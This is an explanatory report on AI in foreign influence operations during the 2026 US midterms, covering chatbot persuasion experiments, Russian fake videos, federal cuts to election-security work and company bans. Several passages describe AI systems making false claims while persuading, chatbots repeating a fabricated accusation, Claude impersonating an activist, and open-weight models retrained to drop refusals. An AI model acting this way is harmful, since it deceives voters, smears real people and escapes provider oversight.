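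The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020 (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118) moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

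The 3.9-point shift is a change in Trump voters' support for Harris on a 100-point scale, not the share of them who switched sides. Somebody whose support for Harris rises from 5 to 9 will almost certainly still vote for Trump. About a third of the effect remained after a month. The fading matters less for an attack two weeks before polling day, because the effect has little time to wear off.

The chatbot persuaded people mainly with facts, and it became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using them. Most of its claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims.

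*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the second large study, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. Its three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these answers with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

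In two of the experiments, some participants only read a 200-word message written by a model. The conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. The message moved readers by about 7 points and the conversation by a little over 10, so a written message produced most of the effect of a conversation, provided that people read it. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that written messages worked, in three experiments with 4,829 people on policies that included divisive ones such as a ban on assault weapons.

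Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasiveness. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that, on American political issues, neither interactive messages nor ones tailored to the individual were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring added little. When their models were given a participant's views and personal details, the average gain was 0.43 points, and no method of personalisation added a full point.

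The models were most persuasive when told to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. This made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible, but often less accurate. Under the facts instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive settings they had found would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

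When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than a model told to use facts. That result is hard to apply to Storm-1516, which makes a single shocking accusation against a named person. None of these experiments tested whether AI makes that kind of smear more believable.

Hackenburg and colleagues took a small version of Llama, a model that anyone can download, and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. An operator could run such a system without OpenAI or Anthropic being able to detect or block it, as the Chinese teams already ran their own models.

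The experiments ended in May 2025, and chatbots have improved since. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### Why a post in a feed is different

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid a fixed fee to anyone who completed at least two turns of conversation, and the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants gave their opinion before and after the conversation, and nobody argued the other side in between.

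Unlike a survey participant, a voter scrolling through X has not agreed to a conversation. The voter may see a post for only a second or two, and can scroll on, mute the account or read a reply that calls the post a fake. Hackenburg and colleagues call engagement the critical bottleneck, because people may refuse to have long, fact-filled conversations outside a survey. Rand, a senior author of both big studies, also considers getting people to engage with a chatbot "a high bar to clear".

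For influence operations, finding strangers who will spend nine minutes arguing about politics with someone they have never heard of has always been harder than finding staff to talk to them. Suppose a Russian operator wanted to have the same nine-minute conversation with 100,000 Texans, which would take 15,000 hours. An AI system could hold all the conversations at once and at little cost, but the Internet Research Agency's 400 people could have held them in about a week, if their English was good enough.

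Participants in the election experiment also knew that they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them. A covert operation would hide the AI, but the evidence suggests that this matters less than whether people pay attention. Waldron describes another study in which a chatbot's arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought a human expert was writing. Hiding a political motive, which an operator in St Petersburg would have, may help more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

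*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that influence operations now use AI to hold covert text conversations with the public. Anthropic described one case in which Claude copied an Iranian activist's style and talked politics with his contacts, who had a reason to reply because they thought they knew the person writing. This method would be harder to use on American voters because the operator would first have to take over or invent an identity they trust.

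### Reach still depends on other people

In 2024 Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told KQED that AI helped operators produce more material and translate it better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. Without a credible way to reach people, he said, "you're going to struggle getting it across".

The 2026 cases suggest that reach depended more on how content was distributed than on whether it was made with AI. One Talarico video drew roughly 857,000 views in a day after three large accounts shared it. Iran's invented journalists reached readers by getting published in real outlets, while the same operators' comments went almost unnoticed. The Chinese campaigns used ChatGPT for text and images but still got only a Category One rating. Storm-1516's 2024 video about Tim Walz, made without AI, seems to have reached more people than the Talarico videos.

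The exception is AI that the operators did not control. Gemini and Copilot repeated the accusation against Talarico, which could have extended the operation's reach to people who had never seen the videos. Nobody has published how many people received such an answer.

American campaigns, which can buy an audience, used AI on a far larger scale than the foreign operations did. The fullest count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes how the group looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports about AI advertisements and checked suspicious ones itself. The group published updates during the campaign, and its latest spending figure is in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

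| Date of count | Advertisements made at least partly with AI | Spending on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 15 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the October count of 220. The dollar figures are estimates of what sponsors spent on the advertisements, not on AI. An advertisement counts even if AI only enhanced part of it. The true total is higher, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and well-made AI footage is hard to spot.

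In the September count, Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the advertisements, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11%. About 69% of the advertisements had no AI disclaimer. By October, over 70% of AI campaign videos had none, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Rogelberg adds that campaigns spent virtually nothing on such advertisements in the previous election cycle.

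If a campaign pays $20 for a thousand views, the Talarico video's first-day views would have cost about $17,000, and $137 million would buy nearly seven billion views. This comparison favors the advertisements in one respect, because it counts all views equally and few American sponsors would risk the lawsuit that an invented accusation of sexual assault could bring. But a Texan who saw a synthetic video about a candidate in October was much more likely to have seen an American advertisement than a Russian fake.

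### Planning, targeting and AI agents

The people who worry most about AI are mainly worried about its use in planning and running campaigns, rather than in writing better articles. Senator Warner told Drozdiak that AI's help with planning and targeting was "a significant evolution in the threat". Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue was concerned about how easily an operator could now run an entire campaign with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents could study the target, make the fake content and distribute it. "It's going to make Russia, China and Iran better," Schafer said.

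None of the studies above tested whether AI made a whole operation more effective. Wack and colleagues measured articles, and the other experiments measured the effects on people who were already reading or chatting. An operation could become more effective without better writing, for example by finding Facebook groups in Ohio that are already angry with a candidate.

An agent could also learn faster than a human team. It could post 50 versions of a story, see within an hour which one real users were sharing, drop the rest and write 50 more like it. Good marketing departments already work this way, but they need staff who know the audience. A small group that could never have hired such staff, such as a militia, might manage with software. More attempts also make it more likely that one will spread widely, and in Overload's case a single repost by Elon Musk was enough to make up for 134 failures.

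Leah Siskind also argues that foreign operators had already used AI this way elsewhere. This is true of planning, at least for the Iranian state institutions that used Claude. Disclosures also come months late, so an agent-run campaign against a Senate candidate could have happened in October and still be unknown outside the operation.

These are good reasons to expect better operations, but the improvement is so far only a forecast. Schafer gave Drozdiak no example of a campaign that agents had run from start to finish, and in the operations that OpenAI exposed in October, people still chose the targets and dealt with editors and employees. The experiments also cast doubt on the more alarming version of targeting, in which AI writes the perfect message for each voter, because personalisation added less than a point. Finding the right audience could have a much larger effect, but the experiments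 did not test it.

Distribution would remain difficult too. An agent can open accounts and post from them, but new accounts have no followers, and hundreds that behave alike are easy to catch. Within days, Linvill flagged the 15 bots that shared the Talarico videos. Ten times as many clips would bring ten times as many hits only if people with huge audiences reposted ten times as many of them, and there are few such people.

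### "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever"

Linvill made the sceptical case to NPR, and research on ordinary campaigning supports him. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Advertisers have money, professional staff and legal access to television, so a foreign operator with a new account and a crude fake should expect to do worse. Linvill was just as doubtful about Spamouflage when he spoke to the Associated Press.

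OpenAI's comparison of its October cases with operations from before AI also supports Linvill's view. Inventing a journalist, using an unwitting employee and having an impostor accuse a candidate are all tactics that worked before 2023, and people still had to think of them.

Linvill co-wrote the DC Weekly study and is not sceptical about AI itself, but he argues that producing more propaganda does not necessarily change more minds. An operation might not need to change minds, though. Linvill thinks it can reinforce beliefs that people already hold, and Wack and colleagues point out that an operator who only wants to flood a conversation does not need to be credible. Volume is useful in itself for both purposes, and a survey that measures changes of opinion would miss most of the benefit.

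The *Nature* experiment offers a little evidence on whether AI can reinforce existing views. A chatbot that argued for a participant's own candidate strengthened their support only slightly, perhaps because that support was already strong. Kaplan of Alethea thought the late Russian attacks were meant to make supporters angrier or more likely to vote, but the experiment did not test for either effect.

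The evidence from the midterms better supports the sceptics. The documented operations used AI mainly to produce familiar material faster, and those that reached an audience did so through old methods. Schafer's prediction could still come true by the next election, particularly if AI agents become able to build accounts that real people want to follow.

### Why the effect on votes is so hard to isolate

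Suppose that 8 million people vote in a state and a fake video reaches 200,000 of them. If it persuades one in a hundred of those viewers to abandon a candidate, the candidate loses 2,000 votes, or 0.025% of the total, which could decide a very close race. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, more than 100 times the size of that loss. No poll would detect the loss, because a pollster would have to question more than 5 million of the 8 million voters to measure the candidate's support that precisely.

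Comparing people who saw the video with people who did not would not isolate the video's effect. Most followers of the right-wing account that helped spread the Talarico accusation were presumably never going to vote for a Democrat, so they would have opposed Talarico at a higher rate than other Texans even if they had never seen it. Researchers can adjust for party and age, but not for everything that makes someone follow such an account.

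The *Nature* experiment avoided this by assigning chatbots at random. X could in principle do the same by hiding a video from a random half of its users and comparing turnout in the two halves. But the ballot is secret, so records would show only whether people voted, not for whom. And if X knew that a video made a false accusation of sexual assault, it could hardly keep showing it to the other half.

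Exposing a fake may itself affect voters. Some who learned that Russia had smeared Talarico might have felt more sympathy for him, while others may have remembered the accusation and forgotten the correction. Some operations, as Drozdiak noted, are meant to influence opinion on broad subjects such as Ukraine, and any effect might appear years later in a vote in Congress.

Measuring what AI added is harder still, because it requires knowing how the same operation would have done without AI. Researchers could compare DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI only because its operators made the switch almost overnight and left their prompts in the articles.

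The election result cannot show whether AI made the operations more effective, although Shalev's election-day headline said readers would find out that night whether the fakes had worked. A candidate can lose for many reasons, and Troy Jackson won despite a fake newscast. Before the election, Alethea, Graphika and Linvill published counts of views, accounts and reposts, which do not measure changed votes. A review by the intelligence agencies could identify who ordered an operation and what they hoped to achieve, but intercepted messages do not show how Texans decided to vote. The Internet Research Agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone around the 2016 election, and researchers still debate what difference they made.

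## What the government and the companies did

Until 2025, three federal bodies did much of the work of identifying fake videos and warning the public about them: the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, the Foreign Malign Influence Center under the director of national intelligence, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. By the 2026 midterms, the Trump administration had closed the task force, scaled back the center and cut CISA's election work. Most public warnings in October came from private researchers.

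### The federal units before 2025

The first Trump administration created the FBI task force after Russia's campaign in 2016. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the task force investigated foreign deception operations and shared information with state and local officials and social media companies. The companies needed this information because they could see how an account behaved but usually not who was paying for it.

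The Foreign Malign Influence Center opened in 2022 and tracked foreign disinformation campaigns for the intelligence agencies. Jessica Brandt, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, ran it during the 2024 campaign.

CISA tested election officials' systems for weaknesses, rehearsed emergencies with them and warned them about foreign threats. In 2024 it also ran a war room to exchange intelligence with state and local officials, and updated reporters every few hours, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

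The military had its own team, the Election Security Group, drawn from the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. According to an opinion article in the Miami Herald, the group could warn officials and platforms about a false story before it spread and help cut foreign operators off from their servers and accounts.

The response to a video in October 2024 shows how these bodies worked together. On 24 October, footage staged by Storm-1516 spread on X, supposedly showing somebody in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up Trump ballots. County officials said the same day that the envelopes and papers were not theirs. The next day the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said in a joint statement that Russians had made the video.

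The federal agencies relied on election workers to determine that the video was false, as Lawfare pointed out at the time, and noted in their statement that the county had already examined the footage. The agencies themselves said who was behind it, which a county election board has no means of finding out.

Two weeks before the 2024 election, intelligence officials also gave a general warning that foreign campaigns would continue after the polls closed, according to Roll Call's *US officials expect foreign meddling to last past Election Day* (2024).

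### How the administration closed or cut them

| Body | Date | What the administration did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | 5 February 2025 | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it |
| CISA's election work | February and March 2025 | CISA put staff who worked on foreign disinformation on leave, paused its election work for a review and cut $10 million from two cybersecurity programmes |
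| Foreign Malign Influence Center | 20 August 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that other offices would take over its main functions |

Bondi closed the task force in a memo on her first day in office. She wrote that this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of further "weaponization". Gabbard's office called the center redundant and accused the previous administration of using it to justify suppressing free speech.

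Drozdiak wrote in Bloomberg that the administration had "dismantled" both units. That is a little too strong for the center, which the Brennan Center describes as a reduced office. Its other duties went to several other offices, which the Brennan Center says fragmented the work. Government analysts were still studying foreign influence in 2026, since they wrote October's classified assessment. The bigger loss was in sharing their findings with state officials, companies and the public.

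The cuts at CISA continued. The administration shed about 1,000 of the agency's employees, and the agency has had only acting directors throughout Trump's second term, according to *40 days to midterms* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* reported in July that Congress cut hundreds of millions of dollars from CISA's budget in 2026. In September 2025, CISA told California that it was leaving a task force that supported the state's county election offices, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

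### The free-speech argument

The administration argues that this work curtailed Americans' speech. In 2020, for example, election officials complained about social media posts, some of them by Americans, and CISA forwarded the complaints to the platforms. A platform that depends on the government's goodwill may treat such a message as an order. If it then deletes the post, the author's speech has been restricted without any law, charge or court hearing. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order that accused the previous administration of pressuring companies to suppress speech under the guise of fighting misinformation.

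Two states and several social media users had taken this complaint to the Supreme Court. In June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the court ruled that they lacked standing to sue. It did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

Wrongly blaming a foreign power can also harm speech by discrediting a true story shortly before an election. In October 2020, 51 former intelligence officials suggested that emails from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. News organisations later authenticated many of the emails.

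When Drozdiak asked what the administration was doing, White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis listed securing voting machines and databases and prosecuting people who break election law. The government can do both even if it should stay out of arguments about what is true.

The argument is much stronger against private requests to platforms than against public statements like the one about Bucks County, in which officials told voters where a video came from and let them and X decide what to do about it. The administration could have banned the private requests and continued to issue public statements.

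Prosecution is also a poor substitute for warnings. The people who make Storm-1516's videos are probably in St Petersburg, where American police cannot arrest them. Prosecutors can reach foreign agents' partners in the United States, but the memo that closed the task force also limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to cases resembling traditional espionage. The 2024 indictment over nearly $10 million in Russian money for American influencers relied partly on that law, so a similar case would be harder to bring under the new policy.

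### What state officials and other critics said

The administration had also cut the infrastructure security work that it presented as the alternative. Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that CISA no longer offered the live exercises and penetration tests (simulated break-ins that expose weak points) that it had provided before earlier elections, ABC News reported. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private testers instead. Shenna Bellows, Maine's secretary of state, called CISA's communications "sporadic and irregular, to say the least" and wanted the intelligence briefings on foreign adversaries to resume.

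Bellows and Minnesota's secretary of state are Democrats, but Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, also told NOTUS that he was worried about Russia, Iran and the "host of bad actors" to whom AI had opened the door. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, was less worried. He said that CISA had continued to check his state's public websites for free, and his office had hired one of the agency's departing election advisers. The advisers who left CISA had together served the whole country, and not every state can hire one.

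On 24 September CISA published a 13-page plan for protecting election infrastructure. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had promised it by mid-August. Early voting in Minnesota had begun six days earlier. The plan covered hacked voter databases, bomb threats and insiders, but named no specific threat from Russia, China or Iran in 2026.

Election officials told PBS that they no longer trusted CISA to help them (*Election officials sound alarm over political interference in midterms*). The people they knew there had left, and some of the replacements had questioned the 2020 result or spread misinformation about it. Early in 2026 the FBI sent state officials a routine invitation to discuss election security. Lyngaas and Perez report in *States’ mistrust of Trump’s fraud crusade could hinder fight against foreign influence* that some federal officials feared by then that suspicion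 of the administration would hinder cooperation and help foreign adversaries.

*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who describe weaker federal cooperation with both technology companies and the states. Bret Schafer told Drozdiak, "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down."

### Who identified the fakes in October

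Private researchers identified the Talarico videos about as quickly as the government had identified the Bucks County one. The videos appeared on 20 October, and Graphika attributed them to Storm-1516 the next day. This counts in the administration's favour, because a private firm has no power over X, so nobody can accuse it of censorship, and voters who followed the news could learn within a day or so that the accusation came from Russia.

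But researchers had much weaker evidence of who made the fake newscasts about Sherrod Brown and Troy Jackson. Intelligence agencies might have established who made them through intercepted messages or payment records, which researchers cannot get.

No federal body is known to have publicly named Russia as the source of any of these fakes before the vote. The New York Times, as quoted by Political Wire, reported that CISA would be "largely absent from the action" on election day. After interviewing nearly a dozen election security experts, CNN reported that federal channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. The Election Security Group was also absent, according to the Miami Herald article.

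Official warnings instead came from Mark Warner and Jim Himes, Democrats whose party was the target, so a Republican voter might reasonably have discounted the warnings. The same statement from an agency under a Republican president would have been harder to dismiss.

No one can say whether a federal warning would have changed any votes. It would probably have reached more Texans than Graphika's post did, and it might have given Google's and Microsoft's chatbots a reliable page to cite the morning they repeated the accusation. But the 2024 statement took about a day to come out, and a warning issued at that speed would have been too late for most of the video's early viewers.

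### Trump's July address and China

The administration did warn the public about foreign threats in July 2026, when Trump said in a prime-time address that election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack and alleged that China had sought to influence the 2020 vote.

James Lindsay wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that Trump gave no evidence that anybody had disrupted an election or miscounted ballots. Citing FactCheck.org, he reported that the Chinese actions Trump described in the speech involved legally acquiring voter rolls, the lists of registered voters that many states make available to campaigns and researchers. A foreign government could use these lists to choose whom to target with messages, but having them would not let it change votes.

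In a public report in March 2021, US intelligence agencies had judged with high confidence that China considered trying to change the outcome of the 2020 election but decided against it. One senior analyst disagreed, believing that China had taken at least some steps to hurt Trump's chances, mainly through social media and official statements. Trump's general claim that China tried to influence the election therefore had some support inside the agencies, but this was a minority view, and the steps the analyst described did not involve election infrastructure.

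Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and Trump did not publicly raise the matter with him. Drozdiak noted that Trump has also repeatedly rejected the agencies' findings that Russia helped his 2016 campaign.

Democrats feared that Trump would use claims about foreign threats to contest a defeat. Warner and Himes told reporters in October that they had rehearsed several scenarios, Matishak reported. In one, the president used an isolated or fabricated piece of intelligence to stop the new Congress from being seated in January. The two asked the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to be available on election day. If Trump made an unfounded claim, Himes planned to go on television and say that no briefing had supported it. He admitted that this would not end such a crisis.

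The plan shows another problem with keeping assessments secret. The agencies published versions of their reviews of the 2020 and 2022 elections, which readers could compare with a politician's claims. Their review of the 2024 election is still classified. A voter who heard a sudden claim about foreign hackers in November 2026 would have had to decide whether to believe the president or a Democrat.

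### After the vote

Democrats won control of both chambers, with about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Crosscheck's *Trump’s 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026). On election night Trump told the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing to accept those results".

He changed his mind within a week. On 9 November he asked on Truth Social whether anybody believed the election had been honest, and wrote, "It's all about the machines, which are far more important than the voter!" AFP's *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat* (2026) reports that he gave no evidence and did not identify the machines. In the posts quoted there and in Schneid's *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results* (2026), he did not blame a foreign government.

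The claims seem to have had no effect. Political Wire's *Trump Failed to Undermine the Nation's Elections* (2026) quotes a New York Times passage judging the Republican defeat too large for anyone to plausibly blame fraud. Raw Story's *Election deniers panic and plot desperate measures* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting, says that by 24 November activists who thought the vote had been rigged were complaining that Trump had not acted on their claims. Crosscheck, a little-known site, wrote in early December that courts had found no irregularities and that every certified audit had confirmed the results.

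The Democrats were therefore partly right. Trump disputed the result, but he is not known to have used intelligence about a foreign power to do so. The new Congress had not yet been seated in early December, and he might have been more tempted if the result had been closer.

### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic told Drozdiak that their policies forbid using their products to spread deceptive content about elections and voting. Both companies have teams that look for covert operations, ban their accounts and publish reports. These teams have banned accounts used by the operators behind the Russian false fronts, Iran's invented journalists and the Chinese electricity comics.

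The reports probably do more good than the bans. A banned user can try again with another email address and phone number, but an invented journalist is much less useful once editors can look up the name. After OpenAI's October report, outlets removed articles and reviewed their procedures. Such reports had also become a main source of information on foreign tactics for much of the public and the press. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) calls the reports by technology firms and independent monitors a "glimpse", which seems right, since each company decides what to publish and when. A company may also have a commercial interest in the subject, as OpenAI and X did in the debate about data centres.

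X suspended the account behind the Talarico videos too late to prevent most of the views, and copies stayed up on other accounts. It might have acted sooner, since it had already flagged the account as possibly using a proxy. A proxy alone is weak grounds for suspension, because many ordinary people use one, and suspending every such account would silence far more Americans than Russians. The combination of a proxy, a month-old account and 15 simultaneous reposts by suspected bots is a better reason to at least limit a post's spread until somebody has checked it.

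In September, Google and Microsoft announced safeguards for the midterms. Microsoft acknowledged that election information is difficult for AI because it changes quickly and may be incomplete or disputed. Five weeks later, both companies' chatbots repeated the accusation against Talarico. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt argued that AI companies should make their chatbots tell users when there is little reliable information on a subject.

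Democratic lawmakers saw a general decline in the industry's efforts. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that senior members of Congress urged social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against foreign influence campaigns, deceptive AI content and false voting information. The article came out on 20 October, the day the Talarico videos appeared.

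### What a model provider can see

If an operator in St Petersburg asks ChatGPT for 20 short comments about a Senate candidate, OpenAI can see the request, the answer, the time, the payment details and the internet address, which may belong to a VPN. This is weak evidence of a foreign operation, because a campaign volunteer in Ohio could ask for the same comments.

The case gets stronger as the user makes more requests. The user may write in Russian, ask for English without any trace of Russian, and upload a weekly report for a superior. If investigators then search online and find all 20 comments on X, each under a different name, they have good evidence of a covert operation.

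OpenAI cannot see who reads the weekly report, who pays for the work, or what the operator does with other companies' tools. The Russian network Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, so if one company had banned it, it could have kept using the other's tool unless the two companies shared information. A ban also does not undo work already done. Outlets kept publishing work under the names of journalists Iran had invented after OpenAI banned the accounts.

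Refusals have similar limits, since an operator can carry on without the chatbot, as the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi did.

### Open-weight models

Bans have no effect on a model that runs on the operator's own computer. A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to produce text. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of ChatGPT and Claude on their own servers, so every request passes through a system they control. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights.

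After that, the developer receives no prompts and has no account to close. It can forbid election deception in the licence, but it cannot detect breaches or recall the copies. Someone with modest technical skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

The Chinese police user's colleagues relied mainly on such models, so when OpenAI banned the user, the operation lost little more than a good tool for editing its status reports. Bans are similarly limited against voice-cloning and face-swapping software that runs on a private computer. Nobody has publicly tied the Talarico videos to a ChatGPT or Claude account, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have had no account to ban.

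Bans are still somewhat useful because they slow operators down and push them towards tools that may write worse English or need more technical skill. Careless operators keep coming back to the big American services, where investigators can read their prompts. A more careful group that works offline becomes visible only when it publishes something, and then X, outside researchers or a government agency has to notice it.
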